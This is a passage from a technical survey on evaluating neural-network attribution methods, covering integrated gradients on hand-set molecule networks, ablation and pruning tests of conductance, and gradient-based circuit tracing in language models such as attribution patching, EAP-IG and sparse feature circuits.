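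This answer key fits the network, but it measures the effect of removing a feature, while IG divides the total change in output among the features. The two disagree when either of two features alone would be enough, because removing one changes nothing, while IG gives each half the credit and would score lower for it. The gap is wider for the tables, where the key is the change in output when a feature drops by one of 100 levels. That change is close to the slope times 0.01, so the test's design favours the plain gradient.

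### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about training by setting the weights themselves. Their images contain coloured patches on a uniform background, and the network outputs the patch colour that covers the most pixels. It detects each colour with a few ReLUs and counts the matching pixels. Only the patch pixels matter, and they all matter equally.

IG failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background, a nearly black grey (20 out of 255 in each channel). The background pixels differ slightly from black, so IG can assign them attribution when the baseline is black. With the true background as the baseline, they get exactly zero.

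This also makes passing the test less impressive. Since every pixel outside the background is relevant, random numbers multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$ would also put all their attribution on relevant pixels. The better test is whether IG gets the signs right, because pixels of the winning colour raise that colour's score and pixels of rival colours lower it.

Zhang and colleagues used the same networks to evaluate the removal tests. They ranked attribution methods by how well each matched the known answer, then by how each did on insertion and deletion. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47, which made insertion useless for ranking methods. The earlier results for Guided IG and Blur IG rest partly on such scores,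 so they deserve less weight.

### How WOMBAT builds its networks

The 14 molecule networks of Matuszek and colleagues also have hand-set weights, and each detects one group of connected atoms, or motif. An atom enters the network as a code for its element and its number of hydrogens, and a bond as a code for its type. In each layer, atom $i$ sends its neighbour $j$ the message

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^{T} W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^{T} W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^{T} W_e),$$

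where $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the atoms, $e_{ij}$ describes the bond, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A message gets through only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all fit. Each atom adds up its messages and subtracts a threshold. To detect a nitrogen with at least four carbon neighbours, for example, the network counts the carbons and subtracts 3. Later layers combine such findings until one atom can confirm the whole motif.

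Every network classified millions of real molecules, including many chosen because they nearly contain the motif, without an error. The researchers then checked whether each attribution method ranked the motif's atoms above the others. The scores below are the average probability that a random motif atom outranks a random other atom, so 0.5 is chance. The network's final step has two versions, one that takes the maximum over all atoms and one that applies a logical "or" whose output never exceeds 1.

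| Method | Maximum | Logical "or" |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

The last three methods were designed for networks of this type. Plain gradients fail on the logical "or" because its output is flat once the motif is complete, another case of saturation. With the maximum, if a molecule contains the motif twice, the gradient reaches only one copy, and IG has the same problem. Sampled Shapley values did slightly better there.

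With the logical "or", IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. For the other three, it did so on 7,621 of 7,660 molecules, 29 of 31, and 964 of 1,137. These scores depend only on the order of the absolute attributions, so they don't show whether the sizes or signs were right.

### A spike near the end of the path

The motif with the 15% failure rate contains a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours. In the example that Matuszek and colleagues analyse, the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour that isn't part of the motif. IG gives this outside carbon more attribution than it gives two of the motif's atoms.

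The baseline is all zeros, so at position $\alpha$ on the path every atom and bond code is $\alpha$ times its real value. A message is a product of three such numbers, so each carbon sends $\alpha^3$. The unit that checks for four carbons therefore has the activation

$$c(\alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

The misplaced attribution then arises as follows:

1. The unit stays off until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91, where $4\alpha^3$ equals 3.
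2. Once it is on, raising the outside carbon's code by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises the activation by $\alpha^2\varepsilon$. The three motif carbons have the same effect, since the unit only counts.
3. The increase passes through three later activations in the nitrogen and two other atoms and raises the output.
4. The gradient for the outside carbon jumps at about $\alpha = 0.96$ and peaks near 0.98. IG adds this spike to the carbon's attribution.

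Yet deleting this outside carbon from the complete molecule leaves the output at 1. The network has one circuit for nitrogens with four carbon neighbours and another for those with three, and the second circuit produces the output once the carbon is gone. The output falls to 0 only when the carbon is partly present.

IG's arithmetic is correct here. The outside carbon does raise the output when the molecule is scaled to 97%. But no real molecule contains 97% of an atom, so the attribution comes from how the network handles inputs it would never receive.

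*AGOP as Explanation* (2026) suggests that IG can fail when pixels combine by multiplication, because each pixel's gradient is small. Multiplication does concentrate the gradient near the end of the path, but the exact integral still gives the right attributions. If the score is the product of 100 pixels that all go from 0 to 1, each pixel's gradient is $\alpha^{99}$, which integrates to the correct attribution of 1/100. With the 50 equal steps that the paper uses, however, each pixel gets about 0.023, so the total is 2.3 instead of 1. The completeness check would reveal this error, but not the one in the molecule, where the total is right.

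### How far the good scores carry over

Matuszek and colleagues deliberately made the problem worse by rebuilding the network for one of the simplest motifs, a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. They added layers that copy earlier results and multiply them by a signal from the neighbouring atoms. This signal is present for any real molecule, so the predictions stay the same. Along IG's path it is only partly present, so the neighbours affect the output and receive attribution. IG was perfect on all 9,999 molecules with the original network, but on only 7.6% of them with the new one.

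The two networks give the same outputs on real molecules but not on the scaled ones in between, so they compute different functions. Implementation invariance guarantees equal attributions only for networks that compute the same function, so it doesn't apply here, even though a chemist would consider these two equivalent.

A network with a more conventional design, which detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond, gave even worse results. IG scored 0.708 and got none of the 9,999 molecules entirely right, while the plain gradient scored 0.788. This network represents oxygen by zeros, exactly like a missing atom, so IG gives oxygen no attribution, the same problem it has with black pixels.

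Matuszek and colleagues caution against using their benchmark to rank methods. It shows that a failure can happen and why it happens, but not how often it happens in trained networks. Scores of 0.999 in one design and 0.708 in another support that caution.

### Consistency, sensitivity and correctness

Of these designs, only a network with a known rule can show that an attribution is correct, and only for that network. The others test for consistency or for sensitivity to the model, and methods that explain nothing can pass them.

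| Test | What a pass supports | What would pass without explaining the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Sensitivity to the model | Fresh noise for every map |
| Shifted inputs | Consistency between equivalent codings | The same value for every pixel |
| Small alterations | Consistency between similar inputs | The same value for every pixel |
| Removal and retraining | Relevance of the pixels to the label in the data | A hand-drawn outline of the object |
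| Planted rule, trained network | Correctness, if the network learned the rule | A map of the intended rule, whatever the network learned |
| Hand-set weights | Correctness for that network | In *AttributionLab*, marking everything but the background may be enough when signs don't count |

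## Ablation and pruning tests of conductance

Conductance divides attribution among parts of a network that a researcher can switch off, so most tests compare a unit's conductance with the change in the output when the unit is removed. In these tests, conductance finds units that matter, but a score based on a single gradient often finds them just as well.

### Removing one filter at a time

In their 2018 preprint, Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 photographs from ImageNet and picked the ten GoogLeNet filters with the highest conductance for each one. They switched off these filters one by one, by setting the bias to minus infinity so that the ReLU always outputs zero. They then measured how far the predicted label's score before the softmax dropped. They repeated the procedure for the three rival scores, and ran a similar comparison on their sentiment network with 100 review sentences.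 The correlations with the measured drops were:

| Score | GoogLeNet | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation does badly partly because it doesn't indicate whether a filter raises or lowers the score. In the sentiment network, switching off some filters lowered the score and switching off others raised it, and for most sentences these effects largely cancelled out.

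The −0.43 for internal influence is odd. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute it to the factors this score omits, which were mostly negative in the sentiment network. But a ReLU filter's activation is never negative, so its average gradient and the effect of ablating it should usually have the same sign. The figure may depend on details of the implementation.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many filters they had to remove before GoogLeNet changed its prediction. The average was 3.7 out of 5,484, and only three photographs needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for just five photographs. So conductance picks out filters that the prediction depends on. The preprint gives no such count for gradient times activation or for random filters, so we can't tell whether conductance is the best way to find them. ImageNet also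 has many similar labels, such as breeds of dog, so a modest drop in the score can change the prediction.

### Why a single gradient predicts removal so well

If a unit has activation $h_j$ and someone sets it to zero, the score drops by approximately

$$G(h) - G(h \text{ with } h_j = 0) \approx h_j\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}.$$

The right side is gradient times activation. The two sides are equal if the score changes linearly as $h_j$ falls to zero. In the sentiment network, little more than a ten-neuron layer separates the filters from the output, so a correlation of 0.99 is unsurprising. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which prunes networks down to narrow tasks, uses this kind of one-gradient estimate when real ablation would take too long.

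Dhamdhere and colleagues call the advantage of gradient times activation an artefact, because removing one filter is "pretty much like computing a discrete gradient". The two are similar, but this is a flaw in the test only if removal is meant to measure something else. Gradient times activation is the better choice for someone who only wants to know the effect of removing one filter, since it predicted that effect better and takes one backward pass.

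Small examples show where conductance can add something, and where its lower correlation may come from:

| Score, and how the activations change from baseline to input | Gradient × activation | Drop when one unit goes to 0 | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(h, 1)$, with $h$ rising from 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_1 - h_2)$, with both rising from 0 to 1 | 0 each | 0 each | ½ each |
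| $h$, rising from 4 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The first two rows are the familiar cases of saturation and of two interchangeable causes. In the saturation case, conductance correctly predicts the effect of removal and gradient times activation doesn't, so removing units one at a time doesn't always favour the gradient. In the case of interchangeable causes, only conductance shows that the units matter.

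In the last row, the unit is already active at the baseline. Conductance counts only the rise from 4 to 5, but setting the unit to zero also removes the 4. Resetting the unit to 4 would lower the score by 1, which matches its conductance. Some of the gap between 0.79 and 0.92 may therefore arise because conductance is measured from a baseline and ablation from zero.

It is hard to tell from the correlations how common saturation was in GoogLeNet, because Dhamdhere and colleagues apparently tested each score on the ten filters that ranked highest by that score. If gradient times activation wrongly gave a filter zero, that filter would have been left out of that score's test.

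*NeurFlow* (2025), which measures the strength of connections between neurons in image networks, reports higher correlations for integrated-gradients scores than for plain gradients and several other methods. It doesn't test gradient times activation, the strongest competing method in 2018, so it doesn't settle whether integrated gradients works better than that method.

### Filters as features for a new classifier

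Dhamdhere and colleagues' other test asks whether the filters that are important for a class also help to recognise it. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. For each label, they averaged every filter's importance over about 30 images and kept the filters with the highest averages. They then trained a simple linear classifier on these filters alone and tested it on about 20 other images per label. The accuracies over all four sets were:

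| Filters chosen by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |

Here conductance does beat gradient times activation, by 12 points with five filters but by only 3.4 points, or roughly a dozen images, with twenty. On the water vessels alone, internal influence was slightly ahead with 15 filters.

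This test measures how well a filter predicts the label, which can differ from how much the network relies on it. Suppose two filters respond identically but the network uses only one of them. The unused filter has a conductance of zero, yet it would be just as useful to the new classifier. If the network used both, they could take up two places on the list but give the classifier no more information than one.

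The version published in 2019 omits both ablation studies, including the count of 3.7 filters. It keeps the feature-selection results for images and adds a similar test on text, in which a network sorts 2,831 questions by the type of answer. Dhamdhere and colleagues used four fifths of the questions to choose the filters and the remaining 566 to test the new classifier. With five filters, conductance reached 86.6%, and internal influence, the next best method, reached 80.6%. With twenty, conductance reached 93.6% and plain activation 92.1%. In both tests, conductance seems to help most when very few filters can be used.

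### Removing many units at once

Shrikumar and colleagues removed units jointly from their small network for handwritten digits. In each convolutional layer, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values for an all-black image, and set them all to those values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. The output was the top label's score before the softmax, minus the average of these scores over all labels.

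| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, one rule throughout | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Conductance was no more accurate than a single gradient, which took a fortieth of the time to compute. DeepLIFT was much better in the second layer with its default rules, which include one that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Approximating the integral with more steps didn't make conductance more accurate, so a poor approximation can't explain its errors.

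Completeness constrains only the sum of the conductances over a whole layer. The conductances for part of a layer can therefore differ from the effect of removing that part, as they do for one of two interchangeable units.

Small biases may explain the near-tie between conductance and the single gradient. In a ReLU network with no biases and a zero baseline, multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies every activation by $\alpha$ and leaves the gradients unchanged, so conductance equals gradient times activation exactly. With small biases, the two would be nearly equal. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same tie elsewhere, because the single gradient fails when the network saturates.

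A less demanding test would only check whether high-scoring groups matter more than low-scoring ones. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) runs this test on a different importance score, using another small digit network. It sorts each layer's units into low-, middle- and high-scoring groups, then removes a group without retraining the network. Removing the high-scoring groups caused much larger drops in accuracy.

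### Pruning ResNet-152

Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance on a much larger image classifier, ResNet-152. They averaged each unit's conductance for the correct label over the training images, with a black baseline. They then set more and more units to zero and tracked accuracy on test images.

In an early convolutional layer, removing the units with the highest conductance first quickly destroyed accuracy. Removing those with the lowest conductance first generally preserved accuracy better than removing units at random. In the dense layer just before the output, however, the order made little difference. Lundstrom and colleagues think importance is spread evenly in this layer because the network has to distinguish 1,000 labels.

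Averaging may also contribute, since a unit that matters greatly for a few labels and little for the rest gets an unremarkable average. Their next experiment fits this explanation. When they averaged conductance over pictures of lemons only, the order of removal mattered in the dense layer too. Removing the highest-ranked units first reduced accuracy on lemons faster than it reduced accuracy on the median class, and faster than random removal did.

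Removing the lowest-ranked units first in the convolutional layer made the network very accurate on lemons, while accuracy on the median class fell below its level under random removal. The high accuracy on lemons may partly be due to the pruned network labeling more images of other things as lemons too, which can't be detected by measuring accuracy only on pictures of lemons.

The experiments compare conductance-based removal only with random removal. They support the claim that conductance carries information about importance, but they can't show that it is worth the extra computation compared with a single gradient.

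Lundstrom and colleagues also ranked units by their contribution to one patch of an image. In a photograph with two traffic lights, they drew a box around the right-hand light and removed the 1% of units that contributed most to the attributions inside the box. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the IG attributions moved to the left-hand light. Removing the 1% of units with the highest ordinary conductance instead lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions across the picture. In a test on pictures of sneakers, removing units linked to the heel lowered the attributions at the heel and raised them elsewhere.

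The shift in attributions is partly circular evidence, because IG was used both to choose the units and to measure the result. The confidence figure is more informative. The units for the right-hand light apparently contributed to the original prediction, but the network did not need them because the picture contained another traffic light. Someone testing only the output would have concluded that these units were unimportant.

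### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Wu, Michel and Briot (2019) noticed in *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* that when a network mistakes something else for a matchstick, the filters that normally contribute most to the "matchstick" score contribute less. One filter had an average conductance of 1.62 for correct matchstick predictions and 0.25 for wrong ones. They therefore trained a second network to predict from the conductances in the last convolutional layer whether the first network was wrong.

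The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong prediction as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Conductance scored between 0.927 and 0.944 on three datasets. The alternative, which measures how often the prediction changes in 100 slightly altered copies of the network, scored between 0.887 and 0.931. The two combined scored between 0.933 and 0.957. On 5,000 test images from 100 classes, the combined detector caught 495 of the 556 errors and raised 630 false alarms.

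The result shows that conductances contain information about errors, but it is weak evidence that they measure importance. Wu and colleagues don't compare them with the activations of the same layer or with the network's own confidence. In the standard Inception v3, which they used for two of the datasets, only an average and a weighted sum follow the last convolutional layer. A filter's conductance there is its change in activation times a fixed weight, so the path integral adds no information. The conductances also add up to the score minus its baseline value, so the detector could have learned partly from the size of the score. That score was 15.8 for a correctly classified matchstick and 11.7 for an orange misclassified as a matchstick.

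### When other units take over

Removal changes the network, and the remaining units may then behave in ways they didn't before. Consider two units, $h$ and $p$, which both copy an input that rises from 0 to 1, and the score

$$F = h + \mathrm{ReLU}(p - 2h).$$

The ReLU is off along the whole path, so $h$ has a conductance of 1 and $p$ has 0. Setting $h$ to zero switches the ReLU on, and the score stays at 1. The score also stays at 1 if only $p$ is set to zero, and it falls to 0 only when both are. Testing single removals would therefore rate $h$ as useless, although it produced the entire score. Both methods are right, because conductance describes how the network reached its output, while removal tests what the network can do without. *The Hydra Effect* reports a real case of this kind, in which attention layers made up for a missing one.

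Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found such awakened units in VGG-16. They examined methods that search for the smallest part of a network that still gives the original output. To show what can go wrong, they designed a pruning procedure that removes active neurons and spares silent ones. Of the neurons left when 10% remained, about 69% had been silent in the intact network. An existing method with a favourable starting point still kept about 8% of such neurons. A small subnetwork that reproduces the output may therefore not be the part that originally produced it.

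Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contribution instead, and compare two scores. One integrates gradients while scaling the activations up from zero, which is the straight-line method rather than conductance. The other is the absolute value of gradient times activation. Both scores are zero for a neuron that is inactive on the given image, so neither can select it. In tests of the image maps built from the selected neurons, the two scores performed similarly, so once again 50 steps of integration improved little on a single gradient.

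Removing a unit can also exaggerate its importance. A unit that is active for almost every image is rarely zero during training, so setting it to zero gives the later layers unfamiliar activations. These can add to the damage, much as deleting pixels can lower a score because the picture looks strange. Resetting the unit to its baseline value may disrupt the later layers less, but the result then depends on the choice of baseline.

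Importance scores are also hard to compare across layers. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) removes single neurons from ResNet32, a small image network, and checks how well several importance scores predict the change in training error. It rescales each layer's scores before ranking neurons across the whole network. Some scores agreed well with the effects of removal under one rescaling method and poorly under another. Conductances from different layers already share a scale because each layer's total is the same, but a unit in a large layer tends to get a smaller share.

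### Language models

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, apply conductance to three language models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. The models have between 33 and 340 million parameters. The researchers sum the conductance of each attention head and neuron over all the words, average it over many examples and keep the units with the highest averages. They find that a few heads and neurons play a key role, some only for documents unlike those in training. They say they prefer attribution partly because removing components is hard to scale up, since one has to interpret each removal in light of what the surrounding components do. Because conductance doesn't reveal a unit's role, they combine it with other methods.

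Other studies of language models use the term "integrated gradients" for a different calculation. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) scales a neuron's value up from zero instead of moving the input along a path. If only that neuron changes, the result is a removal score like that of Arora and colleagues, so checking it against single-neuron removal would test only the numerical approximation.

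*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) compared integrated gradients with the measured effects of changing neurons in seven language models. Estimates from the paper's own gradient-based method correlated better with these effects in all seven. However, the measured effect was a slope, so the test measured sensitivity and suited a method designed to estimate it.

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, removed high-scoring neurons to improve models. They scored each neuron by scaling its weight up from zero and measuring the effect on the model's top answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Using ten examples per task, they searched for the layer and the proportion of top-scoring neurons whose removal gave the highest accuracy. In Llama 2, this raised accuracy from 44.9% to 49.7% on MMLU, a test of general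 knowledge, and from 70.5% to 78.1% on a set of yes/no questions. Removing random neurons left accuracy on both tests about the same or slightly lower.

The gains show that a drop in accuracy is an unreliable test of an attribution score. A neuron that pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer deserves a high score, and removing it should raise the accuracy. The gains don't mean that high-scoring neurons are usually harmful, because Ali and colleagues searched for a layer where removing them helped. Removing them from other layers made the models worse.

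## Integrated gradients in the tracing of language-model circuits

Removing units one at a time requires a separate model run for each, which is too slow for searching a whole language model. The goal is usually to find a circuit, a small set of internal units and connections that accounts for one behaviour, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". The candidates are typically attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons in each layer. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections at this level. Researchers therefore estimate each removal's effect from gradients, and several common estimates are versions of integrated gradients.

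### Activation patching and its one-gradient estimate

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* pairs "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary", with a prompt in which Mary gives the bag, where the correct next word is "John". The metric $m$ is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, copies a single activation from one run into the other, and records the change in $m$. Anything the prompts share, such as the cue that the next word should be a name, does not affect the comparison.

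Let $x$ be the actual prompt, $x'$ the contrasting one, and $a$ the activation of one unit. Written as a drop in $m$, the unit's effect is

$$E_a = m(x) - m\big(x \text{ with } a \text{ set to } a(x')\big).$$

This is an ablation whose reference value comes from the contrasting prompt. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a prompt with 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching, Nanda's shortcut, replaces the experiment with a linear estimate:

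$$E_a \approx \big(a(x) - a(x')\big)\,\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{x}.$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each unit by multiplying its gradient by its change in activation. It needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass to do this for every unit in the model. In a GPT-2 XL example, Nanda puts the speed-up over patching units separately at about 30,000 times. The same formula did about as well as conductance when Shrikumar and colleagues removed many units at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to connections and report that it beat all existing automated methods.

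According to Nanda, the estimate is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends it for finding candidates that real patching can then confirm. Overrating a unit leads to one wasted check, but a unit wrongly scored near zero may never be checked. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of failure that cause such false negatives. Saturation can cause them too, as in the earlier example of $\min(h, 1)$.

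The result also depends on the direction of copying. Nanda copies activations from the prompt with the desired answer into the contrasting run, to test whether one unit is enough to restore the answer. The formulas above use the opposite direction, from the contrasting run into the actual one. In the earlier example of two interchangeable units, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$, suppose both units are at 1 on the actual prompt and at 0 on the contrasting one. Copying either 1 into the contrasting run restores the full output, while copying either 0 into the actual run changes nothing.

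### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with saturation by using the contrasting prompt as a baseline. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), moves the word embeddings in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ in $n$ steps and averages the gradients. The score of a connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$, again written as a drop in $m$, is

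$$S(u \to v) = \big(z_u(x) - z_u(x')\big)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')}.$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$, and $\mathrm{in}_v$ is the input of $v$, which is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The same gradient at $\mathrm{in}_v$ can therefore be used for every connection into $v$. For $\min(h, 1)$, with $h$ going from 0 to 2, averaging the gradient over the path gives the correct change of 1.

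Averaging gradients over blended inputs also lets researchers measure the behaviour by how far the model's whole output distribution shifts from the original (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This divergence is at its minimum of zero on the actual prompt, so its gradient there is zero and attribution patching would score every connection as irrelevant, but the gradient isn't zero on the blended inputs.

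EAP-IG resembles conductance in that both move the input in steps and collect gradients inside the network. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in the unit's activation during that step, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change. For a single unit, the EAP-IG score is therefore internal influence times the total change in activation. Because of this difference, Arora and colleagues call the path integral in EAP-IG misspecified, though they consider it a reasonable approximation of conductance if the activation changes at a steady rate.

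The earlier network with a bent activation path shows what can happen otherwise. Its score is $y \cdot z$, where $y$ rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 while $z$ rises from 0 to 2. The table also includes a version that changes the activations directly.

| Score | What moves | Change that multiplies the gradient | $y$ | $z$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input | During each step | −1 | 1 | 0 |
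| EAP-IG, applied to units | The input | Over the whole path | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| IG on activations | The activations | Over the whole path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0 at both ends, so the EAP-IG scores don't add up to the change in the output. This matters little when researchers use the scores only to choose which connections to keep.

### Measuring faithfulness

Someone who has chosen a circuit can test it by running the model on the actual prompt while every connection outside the circuit carries its activation from the contrasting prompt. If $m(C)$ is the result, the faithfulness of the circuit $C$ is

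$$\frac{m(C) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')},$$

with averages over many prompts. It is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and 0 if it does no better than the contrasting prompt. On the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 small averages 3.80 on the actual prompts and 0.03 on the contrasting ones, so a circuit that scores 3.23 has a faithfulness of 0.85.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from attribution patching, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the connections and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

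- In subject–verb agreement, attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits until they had 1,000 connections. It missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG found.
- When the model had to name the country of a capital, EAP-IG was ahead by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.
- When it had to name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with the divergence measure reached full faithfulness at 2,000 connections, and attribution patching only about half.
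- On the task with John and Mary, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when scored by $m$, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those found by attribution patching on all six tasks, and the same pattern held in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps for EAP-IG, far fewer than image attributions usually need, and circuits found with three to fifty steps were about equally faithful. They suggest that few steps are enough because the two prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image, and because selecting a circuit doesn't require an accurate integral. A simpler method averages only the gradients at the two prompts, which is the trapezoidal rule with a single interval. EAP-IG outperformed this method on only one task, subject–verb agreement. Most of the improvement over attribution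 patching therefore seems to come from using the gradient somewhere other than the actual prompt, and little from following the path between the prompts.

EAP-IG estimated the size of each effect hardly more accurately than attribution patching did, and its ranking of all connections agreed less well with exact patching. But its ranking agreed better on the top fifty or so connections, which largely determine whether a circuit works.

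Comparing a circuit with one that researchers found by hand is a poor substitute for measuring its faithfulness, because missing one crucial connection is enough to break a circuit. For the task with John and Mary, the smallest attribution-patching circuit that contained 90% of the known components had a faithfulness of 0.

High faithfulness can mislead too. Some heads lower the model's score on a task, so a circuit that leaves them out scores higher without describing the model better. Hanna and colleagues suspect this happened in the category task, where the circuits found with EAP-IG scored higher than those found with exact patching, which EAP-IG is supposed to approximate.

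A second test therefore removes the circuit and measures the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should be near 0. The circuit literature calls this score "completeness". It is called the remainder score below to avoid confusion with the completeness property of integrated gradients, which is that attributions add up to the change in the model's output.

### Circuits of learned features

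Attention heads and MLPs are large components that may do many things at once. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build circuits from smaller pieces, which they get from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

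Each direction $v_i$ is a learned feature, $f_i$ is how strongly it is present, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part of $h$ that the dictionary does not capture. The SAE is trained to keep the error small and few features active. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its layer has dimensions.

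Since $h$ depends on $f_i$ through $v_i$, the chain rule gives the gradient for a feature as $\partial m/\partial f_i = v_i \cdot \partial m/\partial h$. Attribution methods can then treat features like any other hidden units. Marks and colleagues score each feature with

$$\big(f_i(x) - f_i(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x')},$$

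where $\alpha$ takes ten equally spaced values from 0 to 0.9. This is the version of IG that moves the activations, the same kind of straight-line path that Apollo Research uses in its Local Interaction Basis. The computer has to process the model one stage at a time, because moving an early activation would disturb the later ones, so the cost grows with the model's depth. Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, and that IG was much more accurate there.

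They tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, in phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". To measure faithfulness, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value over the dataset instead of its value on a contrasting prompt. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons. Human raters also found features easier to interpret, giving randomly chosen features an average score of 52.8 out of 100 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6.

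Part of each circuit remained unexplained, however, because the error terms carried 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also raised the threshold to get a diagram small enough to label by hand. This left one circuit with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

The features were still useful for repairing a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. On balanced data, its output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. A human then reviewed the features with high attributions and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession, such as one for female-related words. Accuracy on the profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell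 to 54.0%. Retraining the final step raised accuracy to 93.1%. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score alone, because the attributions led to an edit that worked as intended.

### Scoring neurons where they fire

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one between 100 features and 1,500 neurons used the wrong neurons. In Llama 3.1, an MLP with input $r$ computes

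$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,r) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,r), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\,h,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Earlier work had scored the coordinates of the output, each of which mixes all the entries of $h$. Arora and colleagues score the entries of $h$ itself. They call these the MLP activations, and suspect that training aligns meaningful features with them because the activation function acts on each entry separately.

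They tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of subject–verb agreement. For each kind, they used 300 pairs of prompts to score the units and 40 other pairs to test the circuits. They kept the units with the highest scores and set the rest to their average values. For comparison, they used published SAEs with eight times as many features as the layer has dimensions, and allowed error terms in those circuits.

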